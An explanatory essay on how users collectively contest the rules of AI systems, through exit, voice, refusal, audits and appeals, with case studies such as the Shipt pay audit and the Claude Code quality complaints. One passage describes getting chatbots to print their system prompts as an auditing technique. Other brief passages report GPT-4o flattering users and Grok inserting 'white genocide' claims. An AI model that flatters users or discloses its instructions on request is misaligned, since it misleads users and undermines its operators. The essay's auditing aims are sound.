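# How Users Can Collectively Contest the Rules of an AI System

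## What the rules of an AI system are and how groups can contest them

People who use an AI system, or are affected by its decisions, sometimes work together to change how it behaves. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes one such dispute in China, where users of AI companions (chatbots that people keep as friends or partners) objected to "one-size-fits-all" restrictions that applied in much the same way to adults and minors, and to casual and long-term users. They proposed graded access instead of outright removal and linked their private losses to a common cause, but they did not agree on how to act.

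Members of a group in that position can appeal, or help write the rules where the company lets them, though they may be heard without having any power. They can protest while still using the service, as the #keep4o campaigners did when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, or leave together, as the QuitGPT boycott asked ChatGPT subscribers to do. They can also withhold their data or work, or take legal action. The results depend on which decision the group wants to change and what the company would lose by refusing.

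### Where the rules sit

A rule of an AI system is any standing decision about what the system does, for whom and on what terms. It may be a sentence in a published policy, a behavior the model learned in training, or a software setting that users never see. The developer, the company that trains the model, makes most of these decisions, but another company that runs a service on top of the model can add its own. The rules are found in at least seven places. The times given below are approximate.

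| Where the rule sits | Example | How fast it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Training, which gives the model its habits | An April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days | Days to restore an earlier version; weeks or months to train in new behaviour |
| Model specification, the developer's published description of how its models should behave | In a 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI barred its models from steering users toward an agenda of their own | A day to edit the text; behaviour changes only after further training |
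| System prompt, the standing instructions that a service puts ahead of each conversation | In May 2025 an edit to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated replies | Minutes to hours |
| Filters, which block some requests or answers, and routing, which picks the model that replies | In September 2025 OpenAI began passing some emotional ChatGPT conversations to a different model from the one the user had picked | Hours to days |
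| Usage policy, the terms on which people may use the service | A clause naming the courts in which users must bring a claim | Days to weeks, depending on notice |
| Decision to retire a model | OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT in August 2025 and gave it back to paying users within days | About a day in either direction, as long as the company can still run the model |
| Contracts with large customers | Google's Project Nimbus contract with the Israeli government, under which Google cannot withdraw its services | Often years |

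A company can grant a change to a system prompt in an afternoon, but it can also reverse the change a month later, when attention has moved on. A contract is slower to change and can defeat a campaign that would have worked elsewhere. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) traced 43 disputes over AI systems, two of which involved protests by Google's own employees. Protest ended the company's work on Project Maven, a US military contract, but failed against the Nimbus contract. Pi and colleagues attribute that failure to Google's business interests and to the contract itself.

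Several rules can also produce the same behaviour. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a subject, the refusal may come from training, the prompt or a filter, so a group that gets a sentence added to the published specification may see no change in the answers.

### One decision, or the rule behind it

Most disputes begin with a particular result, such as a wrong answer, a rejected application or a cut in somebody's benefits. A company or agency under pressure will often reverse that result without changing the rule that produced it. In Arkansas, officials used an algorithm to set the hours of home care for people on Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Nearly half of them lost a substantial number of hours. As Pi and colleagues recount, the state made adjustments for individual plaintiffs but resisted a system-wide audit or any change to the algorithm. It gave up the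 algorithm only after lawsuits and a public outcry.

Individual remedies matter because a disabled person who has lost a carer needs those hours back now, whether or not the formula changes. But each exception also removes from the dispute someone with a strong reason to pursue it, and the same formula still applies to the next applicant. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes that appeals should feed back into how institutions make the rules, with public, aggregated reports showing how challenges change both outcomes and rules over time. Without some such link, an appeals office can reverse bad decisions for years while the rules that cause them stay the same.

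In 2020, British school-leavers protested against the rule itself, the algorithm that had assigned their A-level grades. The government dropped the algorithm and used teachers' assessments, rather than correcting the grades of those who complained. It mattered a good deal that ministers had these assessments to switch to.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Much of the thinking about how dissatisfied people change an institution goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. It considers how members respond when an organisation declines, such as when a firm's product or a school's teaching gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, petition or agitate, which he called voice. Managers see exit in falling revenue and learn through voice what members think went wrong. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, keeps some members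 from leaving before they have tried voice.

Easy exit can weaken voice by removing the people most likely to use it. Suppose the teaching at a state school gets worse. The parents who care most about teaching notice early, and they are also the ones who would have raised the problem at meetings. If there is a private school nearby that they can afford, they move their children there. The state school loses its best critics, and because its money comes from taxes, it loses little funding when they leave. The chatbot equivalent would be an expert user who notices a change on the first morning and by evening is running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and use without the developer's service.

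Yet the ability to leave also gives a complaint weight, because a manager listens more closely to a customer who has somewhere else to go. The two claims are compatible because people can threaten to leave only while they remain customers and the manager has a reason to keep them.

In a follow-up to *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* first published in 1974, Hirschman (1980) concluded that the book had understated the case for voice. He had assumed that little besides loyalty makes leaving hard, which is often wrong. A firm that has spent time and money teaching a supplier what it needs must spend both again if it switches, and a person whose chatbot has a year of shared history in its memory faces a similar problem. Hirschman also stressed that a silent departure gives far less information than a detailed complaint. Suppliers may not even notice departures if unhappy customers circulate among several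 equally poor suppliers, because each gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones.

### The argument as a game

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) recasts Hirschman's argument as a game between a citizen and a government that has just taken something from her. Here, a group of users takes the citizen's place and a developer takes the government's. The developer has changed a rule, which moves a benefit worth 1 from the users to the developer. E is what the users get by leaving, c is what they lose by protesting, and L is what keeping them as users is worth to the developer. Each line below gives the users' payoff and then the developer's.

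- The users leave: E, 1
- The users stay and keep quiet: 0, 1 + L
- The users protest, and the developer chooses:
  - it restores the old rule: 1 − c, L
  - it ignores them, and the users choose again:
    - they leave: E − c, 1
    - they stay: −c, 1 + L

Solving such a game starts with the last move. With E = 0.3, c = 0.2 and L = 1.5, users whom the developer has ignored get 0.1 if they leave and −0.2 if they stay, so they leave. The developer expects this. It would get 1 from ignoring the protest and 1.5 from giving in, so it gives in. Protest therefore gives the users 0.8, compared with 0.3 for leaving at once and 0 for staying silent, so they protest.

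Small changes in these values undo this result. If E is −0.1 because no rival service is any good, ignored users stay. The developer then collects 2.5 by ignoring them, so their best choice is not to protest. If E is 0.3 but L falls to 0.6, the developer would rather lose the users than the benefit, so they leave without protesting. If E is 0.3 and L is 1.5 but c rises to 0.8, the developer would give in to a protest, but the users would net only 0.2 from it, so they leave and get 0.3 instead.

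Voice works in this game only if the users can credibly leave (E is above 0) and the developer needs them more than it needs the change (L is above 1). Clark and colleagues say that Hirschman's book had the causation backwards. Hirschman wrote that people often decide whether to leave by judging how well voice might work, but in the game voice works because they could leave. Comparing L with 1 is also a fair way to define a group's leverage, as the loss it can credibly impose, or the benefit it can withhold, relative to what the developer would lose by making the demanded change.

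In a longer version of the game, the developer first decides whether to change the rule. If it depends on users who could leave, it never changes the rule, so those users get what they want without protesting. Open conflict occurs only when at least one side is unsure about the other, so the protests that researchers can observe are a skewed sample of users' influence. A lack of protest is also hard to interpret. East Germans looked loyal for decades, until Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989 and gave them a way to leave. Within months they were protesting in the streets, and it became clear that the government had depended on them. Uncertainty can even help users who cannot leave, because a developer that doesn't know whether they can may give in to them. These users therefore have a reason not to reveal that they cannot leave.

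Clark and colleagues recognise that protest also hurts the government, but in their game it does so equally whether or not the government gives in, so it has no effect on the choice. That is reasonable for a single march, but the game leaves out campaigns that keep draining the developer's staff time, reputation or political goodwill until the rule changes. If these continuing losses exceed 1, the developer should give in even to users who have no alternative.

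Evidence from Reddit, where volunteer moderators run the forums, does not quite fit Hirschman's theory. In *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, Smith and Hill (2026) followed 316 forums between September 2020 and May 2022, all of which had a public quarrel involving their moderators. They counted complaints about moderators, departures of active members, and changes to the rules or the moderating team. In their statistical model, a typical forum with 0.10 complaints a day has a 22% chance of some change within a period that averaged 37 days, compared with 38% for one with 1.23 complaints a day. Raising the share of active members who left from zero to 2.2% increased the chance only from 32% to 33%. Hirschman's account would suggest a stronger link between complaints and change when more people are leaving, but the study did not find one.

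These are correlations, and an unpopular new rule can cause complaints as easily as complaints can cause a new rule. However, Smith and Hill also find that complaints are associated with change in the following period. They count both crackdowns on critics and concessions as changes. Volunteer moderators lose no income when a member leaves, so L is probably small for them, whereas a company with subscribers has more to lose. Smith and Hill also measured actual departures, while the game depends on the threat of leaving. Their study is therefore better evidence that complaints carry information that departures do not than evidence against the game.

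### Why refusal needs its own place

Besides exit and voice, groups can use refusal, which means staying in the relationship while holding back something the other side needs. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) describes Uber and Lyft drivers who switched off their apps at agreed times, so that the pricing software registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares. *Data Leverage* (2020) uses the term "data strike" for a related tactic, in which people withhold or delete data so that an organisation has less with which to train and run its technology. People can do this without closing their accounts.

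Clark and colleagues would class much of this as exit, since they count any withdrawal of loyalty as exit, including reduced effort. The two are worth separating for AI services because a developer may take several things from the same person, such as a fee, data and sometimes labour, and that person can withhold one of them without giving up the service. If rival services are poor, a threat to leave carries no weight, but a threat to refuse can still carry some. People who were never customers can also refuse, as when a data labeller stops labelling. Refusal is weaker when the developer already has what it needs. A trained model keeps what it learned from data that people later delete, and according to *Data Leverage*, the force of such strikes depends on how far regulation can compel companies to retrain or delete their models.

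### Why too few people join

The game treats the users as one player, but real users have to organize first. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why groups often fail to do this, a difficulty known as the collective action problem. Suppose 10,000 users would each gain $20 from the return of an old rule. Joining the campaign takes time worth $5 to each user, and each person who joins raises its chance of success by one in ten thousand. If everybody joins, success is certain and each person comes out $15 ahead. But if the rule returns, it returns for everyone, including those who stayed out, so joining raises a user's own expected gain by only a fifth of a cent. Each user therefore does better by staying out, whatever the others do, and the old rule doesn't return.

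Olson's remedies were small groups, in which one member may benefit enough to make acting alone worthwhile, and rewards that only participants receive. Leaving avoids part of the problem, since a user who switches to a rival service benefits whatever anyone else does. But leaving, like protest, puts pressure on the developer only if many users do it.

Hirschman accepted that people free-ride on the protests of others, but he thought they sometimes feel the effort of taking part as a benefit, because it can be the next best thing to winning. He expected this where a public interest is at stake. For example, he expected customers to leave a food company quietly if its product tasted worse, but to complain if it endangered health. He also thought the desire to take part was unstable and prone to sudden bursts, so a large crowd in a campaign's first week may not last. Clark and colleagues assume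 that groups have already solved the collective action problem, and note that solving it may be necessary for influence but is far from sufficient.

### People with no account to cancel

AI systems affect many people who never signed up for them. Workday's customers are employers, who use its software to screen job applicants. Applicants have sued the company, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it only supplied software and made no hiring decisions, but the court rejected that defence, as Pi and colleagues report. In one case that DeVrio and colleagues collected, pedestrians in Arizona threw rocks at self-driving cars that Waymo was testing and slashed their tyres. The pedestrians had never agreed to share the road with the cars.

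In the terms of the game, these affected non-users have no E because they have nothing to leave, and their L is close to zero because the developer earns nothing from them as customers. A developer that looks only at revenue will ignore them. They have to get help from someone with leverage over the developer, such as a court, a regulator or the employer that pays for the software, or find something physical to obstruct. Some users are hardly better off. A driver who relies on a ride-hailing app to pay the rent can't afford to close their account.

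### Workarounds that leave the rule alone

DeVrio and colleagues gathered 96 documented cases, containing 169 separate responses to harm from algorithms, and sorted the responses by their effect on power. Protecting means using whatever freedom people have to make their own or others' dealings with the system less harmful. Pressuring means trying to gain power over the people who control the system. Strengthening means building a group's capacity to protect or pressure later. For example, San Diego residents read the documents on a proposed network of "smart" streetlights to sharpen their case against it. One action can serve more than one of these purposes. The drivers who switched off their apps protected their income and put some pressure on the companies. DeVrio and colleagues did not try to rate how well the responses worked.

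Protecting users from a rule tends to bring relief sooner than changing it, but only within the limits the system sets. Amazon put AI cameras in delivery vans, and the software often penalised drivers who had done nothing unsafe. Some drivers began braking twice at stop signs, once for the camera and once to see the road. This presumably reduced their penalties, but the rule about braking didn't change. On the hotel site Booking.com, users who distrusted the way the software calculated ratings adjusted the scores they entered until the result looked right. That worked until they wanted to give a hotel less than 2.5, because the software could not produce a lower rating and only the company could change that.

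A good workaround can also weaken the group that uses it. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) distinguishes people who withhold data only to escape surveillance from those who withhold it to launch a public campaign against surveillance, and the game suggests why the difference matters. In the earlier example, the users won their protest with E at 0.3, c at 0.2 and L at 1.5. Suppose a workaround now makes staying under the new rule worth 0.4 to them instead of 0. If they protest and the developer ignores them, they get 0.2 by staying and 0.1 by leaving, so they stay. The developer knows this and ignores any protest. The users therefore have no reason to protest, and they get 0.4 instead of the 0.8 they could have had without the workaround.

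## Finding the rule, its effects and who can change it

A group that wants to change how an AI system behaves first has to work out which rule it is up against and who controls that rule. The steps go roughly in this order:

1. Describe the unwanted behaviour narrowly enough that a stranger could check it. "The chatbot got worse" is too vague, but "it refuses questions about drug doses that it answered in June" will do.
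2. Find the kind of rule that produces the behaviour, such as training, a prompt, a filter, a default setting or a contract.
3. Show that it is a pattern and not one person's bad luck.
4. Identify who can change the rule, which may not be the company whose name is on the screen.
5. List what that party depends on: revenue, data, work, reputation or legal permission.

### One complaint with three causes

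In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, complained that it had become careless and forgetful. Many suspected Anthropic of weakening the model to save computing power. According to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), the most detailed complaint appears to have come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD. She found that between late February and early March, the tool went from reading several files before changing anything to editing almost at once. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the model's full reasoning from view without reducing it.

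Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released an update that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again on every later turn, so the tool kept losing track of why it was doing things. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
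- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. One internal test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the line came out on 20 April.

Each cause called for a different demand, although users saw one long decline. Anthropic had chosen the default and could be persuaded to change it. The bug was unintentional, so a report that engineers could reproduce was enough. A campaign to retrain the model would have addressed none of the three causes. The company's account may be incomplete, since Laurenzo dated the start of the decline to late February, before the first of these changes.

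One useful clue for outsiders was that the problems did not affect the API, the interface through which other software calls the model directly. Sending the same prompts through the API and the app is an easy test. If the problem appears only in the app, the cause probably lies in the settings, prompt or filters around the model. Other signs are weaker. A refusal that arrives instantly and always in the same words suggests a filter, and a change on a day with no new model suggests an edited prompt or setting. Some chatbots will also print what look like their instructions when asked. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reports getting such a text in 2024 from Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, but calls it only "realistic-seeming". A model can make up a plausible prompt, so a group should look for other evidence too.

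The last two steps were easy here. Anthropic trained the model and ran the service, so it could make every change itself. It also had a lot to lose. Nolan put its annualised revenue at $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and wrote that it was reportedly preparing to go public and had built its reputation on being more open than its rivals. Restoring a default would use some computing power and slow replies, but these are small drawbacks compared with losing the goodwill of its heaviest users.

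### Where outsiders get evidence

A published specification shows what the developer intended. If the system breaks it, the group can ask the company to follow its own rule, which should be easier than winning a new one. Change logs help date a change, but few people read them. Anthropic listed the March change in its log and announced it in a pop-up, but many users still complained that nobody had told them.

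Users can also collect evidence themselves by repeating test prompts or pooling screenshots. In Europe, they can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes how the non-profit Worker Info Exchange files such requests for drivers and other app workers, sometimes with the help of a court. In one case, the group challenged Uber's decision to close a driver's account by comparing the driver's location records with activity on the driver's phone.

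Companies often answer these requests poorly, and the files contain only what the company chose to record. Uber argued that it might have to withhold full location histories to protect passengers' privacy, although drivers could have logged their own routes. If a public body operates the system, users can also file freedom of information requests.

### The Shipt Calculator

Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by Target, used to pay its workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value, before tips. In spring 2020 it began testing a new, unpublished formula. Shipt said the new formula was fairer because it reflected factors such as mileage and shopping time, but many workers thought they were earning less. Each worker could calculate what the old formula would have paid for their own orders, but this wouldn't show how the change affected other workers.

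Organisers working with Coworker, a non-profit, asked workers for screenshots of their pay histories and typed the figures into a spreadsheet. This took hours, so Calacci and Pentland helped them build the Shipt Calculator, a bot that workers could text. It extracted and stored the pay, tip, date and order value from each screenshot. The organisers preferred texting to a website because many workers had no desktop computer. After sending in ten orders, a worker could use the bot to see what the old formula would have paid. Olson recommended this kind of reward, which only participants receive, but the researchers did not test whether it attracted workers.

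By October 2020 the bot had received 5,684 orders from 201 workers. Calacci and Pentland treated any order whose pay did not match the old formula as a new-formula order. The software that read the screenshots sometimes dropped a digit, turning $16 into $6, and such an error could make an old-formula order look like a new one. They therefore removed orders whose figures did not add up, unusually large orders, and workers with fewer than ten orders. That left 5,271 orders from 140 workers, including 3,119 orders under the new formula.

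The researchers compared the actual pay for each of those orders with what the old formula would have given. On average, workers gained 57 cents an order, but 41% of them earned less than before, and half of those who lost were down by at least 10%. The same people lost every week, so a few bad orders could not explain it. Shipt had also moved workers to the new formula at different times, some as early as February and others in mid-October, with no pattern that the researchers could find, so two workers comparing their pay in July might have been on different formulas without knowing it.

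Shipt could have truthfully said that average pay had gone up for these workers. The researchers found the cuts only by comparing each worker's pay with what that worker would have earned before.

The 41% describes the people who sent in screenshots, not Shipt's workforce of about 200,000. Organisers recruited them on worker forums and presented the bot as part of a campaign, so people who suspected a cut had more reason to take part. Even a random sample of 140 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The study does establish that Shipt cut the pay of dozens of people without telling them. It cannot explain why those people lost pay, because the bot recorded little besides pay. *Gig2Gether* (2025), a later project on data-sharing among gig workers, also points out this limitation. The method worked only because Shipt had published the old formula. If both formulas had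 been secret, the researchers would have had nothing to compare the new pay with.

Some Shipt workers went on strike in October 2020. Calacci and Pentland measured the pay cuts but not whether the campaign influenced the company. They acknowledge that no group had yet used the tool without a researcher's help.

### Twenty-two broadcasters test four chatbots

To test a chatbot, a group has to write its own questions and agree on what counts as a bad answer, because there is no pay formula to check against. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised such a test with the BBC. For their report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They worked in 14 languages and chose questions that audiences had asked. Journalists then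 rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and slanted wording.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31% of answers. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, while no other chatbot exceeded 37%. A broadcaster working alone would have had only about 30 answers from each chatbot. A developer could have blamed the faults in those answers on the language or the country, but that is much harder to do when the same faults appear in 14 languages.

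The design probably made the chatbots' sourcing look somewhat worse than it is in ordinary use. The prompts asked each chatbot to rely on the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few people would type, and the raters worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The developers had updated their models in the meantime, so the first audit may or may not have caused the improvement. Refusals also fell, from 3% to 0.5%, but the broadcasters did not count this as progress, because the chatbots now attempted more questions whether or not they could answer them well.

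The broadcasters asked developers to publish their error rates by language and market. The EBU (2025) also pressed regulators to enforce existing laws, and news organisations based a campaign, Facts In: Facts Out, on the results. In July 2026, the EBU was still asking for enforceable accountability (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). It had shown a pattern of errors and knew which companies could fix it, but the evidence did not give it the power to make them act.

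### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a group thinks that a chatbot's new version refuses legitimate medical questions more often than the old one. The group sends 50 prompts to each version. The old version refuses 5 (10%) and the new one refuses 10 (20%). Although the refusal rate doubled, the difference is only five answers and could be due to chance.

The standard error is a measure of how far a result like this typically strays through chance. For two refusal rates p₁ and p₂, each measured with n prompts, the standard error of the difference is

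√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

With 50 prompts per version, the standard error is about 0.071, so the observed difference of 0.10 is about 1.4 standard errors. Researchers usually look for about 2. If the two versions really refused equally often, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. With 200 prompts per version and the same rates, the standard error falls to 0.035 and the difference is about 2.8 standard errors, a gap that chance would produce about once in 200 tries.

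Four people with 50 prompts each can detect a change more reliably by pooling their results. If the refusal rate has doubled, the group has about an 80% chance of getting a result above 2 standard errors, compared with only about 30% for one person with 50 prompts. Some people testing alone would miss the change and wrongly report that nothing had happened.

The calculation assumes 200 different prompts. Sending one prompt 200 times shows only how much the answer to that prompt varies. Users can get stronger evidence by sending the same set of prompts to both versions and looking at those where the outcome changed. If the new version refuses 25 prompts that the old one answered, and answers 5 that the old one refused, the totals can still be 20 and 40 refusals out of 200, but the net change of 20 is about 3.7 times its standard error (√(25 + 5) ≈ 5.5). The evidence is stronger because differences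 between easy and hard prompts no longer add noise.

### How a test can still mislead

People tend to test a chatbot with prompts they have already seen fail, which helps them find faults but gives a poor estimate of how common those faults are. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had AI models play people of different races, genders and political views and make everyday choices, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. They searched for situations in which the groups chose differently, dropped weak results and generated new versions of some situations that had failed. This produced 506 cases of bias, but they acknowledge that such a search cannot show how often bias occurs.

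A campaign can make the same mistake without noticing. If it compares two identical versions on 20 topics and publicises whichever result looks worst, there is about a 64% chance that at least one difference will pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group should choose its prompts before it sees any answers, and check a surprising result with new prompts. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots* recommends collecting prompts from real users. Ordinary users also notice failures that experts miss, according to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), although no fixed group of testers can cover everything people might type.

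Judging the answers is also difficult. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 people which of their cases most deserved a review, and some participants did not select stereotypes they found believable. When female characters were quicker than male characters to raise an alarm about a stranger, one participant objected to the portrayal of women as fearful and another thought it was realistic. Written criteria and more than one rater per answer would help, but a group whose members share a prejudice may still miss it in the answers.

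Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question from one day to the next. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions daily over ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but in a few cases a model was clearly inconsistent. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes how users posted pairs of outputs side by side during the Claude Code dispute. Such a pair proves that the bad answer occurred but gives almost no idea how often.

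Companies also change systems without a new version number. The three Claude Code changes reached different users at different times, and Anthropic admitted that it could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. Its own tests also failed to reproduce the problems initially. OpenAI has begun switching some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to another model, so the model name on the screen does not always show which model replied. Each test record should therefore include the date and time, the app, the subscription plan, the model name and the settings. Without those details, pooling the records can make a large change for some users look like a small average change for everyone.

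Once a company withdraws an old version, nobody outside the company can test it again, so a group that cares about a behaviour should start running its test prompts before anything goes wrong.

### What 43 disputes show about resistance

The other side may reject even good evidence. Pi and colleagues studied how institutions respond when people challenge their AI systems. They found 87 candidate cases by searching a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and adding cases from news reports and two earlier studies. They kept a case only if identifiable people had taken concrete action and made specific demands of an identifiable institution, which ruled out manifestos and general online discussion. They stopped at 43 cases, when further cases no longer added anything new to their categories.

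Public-interest groups took part in 31 of the 43 disputes, and affected individuals in more than half. Unions, professional bodies and groups of employees were involved in 14, and regulators in 12. Individuals acted alone in only two disputes. In one, Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a customer about a fare, and in the other, a man accused McDonald's of recording customers' voiceprints at a drive-through.

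Challengers objected to particular outputs, a system's design, its use in a setting such as policing, the institution's conduct, or the data centres behind the system. Many disputes began with one bad result and widened. Pi and colleagues sort the institutions' resistance into six kinds. The right-hand column of the table draws partly on their advice to challengers.

| Response | Example | What helps against it |
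|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity | A record of who built the system, who ran it and who set the rule |
| Deny or play down the harm | An executive at NEDA, a US eating-disorder organisation, accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot | Dated screenshots from several people |
| Restrict who can complain, and where | Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company based in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it | Early advice on which courts and regulators have power over the company |
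| Defend the system | Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the A-level grading system "robust" | Arguments about fair procedure as well as accuracy |
| Keep its workings secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for Medicaid budgets was a trade secret | Records that people can collect for themselves |
| Concede slowly or in part | Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace the formula, and a court held it in contempt over delays in 2025 | The same tests, repeated after the promise |

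The Idaho case also shows how a group can contest a secret formula. The plaintiffs could not examine it, so they argued that the state had given them no meaningful way to challenge their cuts. That argument did not depend on knowing how the formula worked, and it led to the 2017 settlement.

Pi and colleagues coded 16 of the 43 disputes (37%) as ending with the institution abandoning the system. This share can't be treated as a success rate. The collection leans towards abandonment because one of the earlier studies they took cases from was about institutions abandoning algorithms. The figure is also a poor guide to disputes with chatbot developers, since only four of the 43 disputes concern what a chatbot told people.

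Publicity also distorts estimates of how often campaigns succeed. Imagine 1,000 campaigns, of which 100 succeed. If journalists cover 30% of the successes but only 5% of the failures, the public record will contain 30 successes and 45 failures, and the success rate will look like 40% instead of 10%. The rate can also look too low, because successes go uncounted when a company gives in quietly after a few emails.

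Pi and colleagues acknowledge that their sources favour high-profile disputes, and they aim to describe tactics rather than estimate the odds of success. To estimate those odds, researchers would have to list campaigns when they begin, before anyone knows how they will end, and follow all of them.

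## Appealing decisions and turning appeals into a rule change

In an appeal, a user asks a company to reconsider one of its decisions. The user usually only has to fill in a form and wait, and the company risks little by offering appeals. Most of the evidence on how appeals work comes from content moderation, where social networks decide which posts and accounts to allow.

### The stages of an appeal

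A full appeal has five stages:

1. Notice: the company tells the user what it has done.
2. Reasons: it names the rule and explains how the user broke it.
3. Internal review: someone at the company looks at the decision again.
4. Outside review: an independent body does the same.
5. Remedy: the company restores the post, reopens the account or lifts the penalty.

Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude, although the picture followed its rule about blurring nipples. In December 2025 the photographer appealed to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews such decisions. The Centre sided with the photographer, and Meta, which owns Facebook, restored the picture in March 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

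The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) turns these stages into legal duties. Under Article 17, companies that host users' content must give reasons when they remove it or suspend an account. Article 20 requires online platforms to run a free complaints system that users can access for at least six months after a decision. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision. In every case, it must explain the result and say that outside review is available, and it cannot leave the complaint to software alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to any certified outside body, such as Appeals Centre Europe. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reprints these provisions.

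Meta also has an outside reviewer, the Oversight Board, which it set up in 2020. Users can ask the Board to take a case once Meta has rejected their appeal, and Meta can refer cases itself. The Board accepts very few cases. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual cases, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, but the Board's recommendations for changing the rules are non-binding, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains.

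| Outcome | Who decides | Does it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Result of an internal complaint (Article 20) | The company | Yes, but the company judges whether the complaint gives sufficient grounds |
| Out-of-court decision (Article 21) | A certified outside body | No; the company must engage in good faith but can reject the decision |
| Ruling on a case | Oversight Board | Yes, because Meta has committed itself to obey |
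| Policy recommendation | Oversight Board | No; Meta has promised only to answer it publicly |

An outside reviewer can therefore force Meta to restore a photograph, but none of these procedures can force it to rewrite the rule on nudity.

### What the overturn rate leaves out

Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible for review. It made about 10,300 decisions, which took 65 days on average. In 72% of them, the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the Centre ruled in the user's favor by default. It examined the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

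A default win may change nothing for the user. More than 5,000 of the eligible disputes concerned suspended accounts, but platforms supplied the material for fewer than 150 of these. The Centre says frustrated users write to it every week. It also lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions. In cases from three civil society groups, it sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions, about two-thirds of them in the groups' favour, and knew of only a handful that platforms had implemented.

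The 59% comes from appealed cases, which are not a random sample, so it doesn't show what share of all moderation decisions are wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they think they can win, and organisations can choose which posts to dispute. Nearly half of the decisions that the Centre reviewed on their content concerned posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of those cases. Without them, the overall rate drops to 48%. For suspended accounts, the rate was only 35%. The overall rate could therefore change if different people complained, even if moderation stayed the same.

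To estimate the true error rate, independent reviewers would have to check a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody contested.

### Thirty errors corrected, 470 left standing

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a month and 500 of them are wrong. A tenth of the people affected by the errors file appeals, and 30 of those 50 appeals succeed. The company corrects those 30 errors, but the other 470 stand, and the system makes another 500 the next month. Someone who looked only at the appeals would see a 60% overturn rate, although the system gets 5% of its decisions wrong.

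Now suppose the company changes the rule and halves the error rate. That prevents 250 errors a month, including many that would have harmed people who never appeal. If a tenth of those still affected appeal and 60% of them win, the company corrects 15 more errors and 235 remain. Appeals alone would correct 250 errors a month only if 83% of the people affected appealed.

A rule change can also do harm that a single correction does not. If a social network loosens its hate-speech filter, it may remove far fewer innocent posts but let more abuse through. So the company has good reason to want more evidence before changing a rule than before restoring one post.

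Appeals also tend to leave bad rules in place because the reviewer usually asks only whether the company followed them. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, checks whether decisions followed the platform's own policies, so a user loses if the platform correctly applied an unfair policy.

### How a lost appeal changed Meta's policy

In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a video of Joe Biden edited to make it look as if he was touching his adult granddaughter inappropriately. In the original footage he was placing an "I Voted" sticker on her chest. Another user reported the video. Meta left it up, so that user appealed to Meta and then to the Oversight Board.

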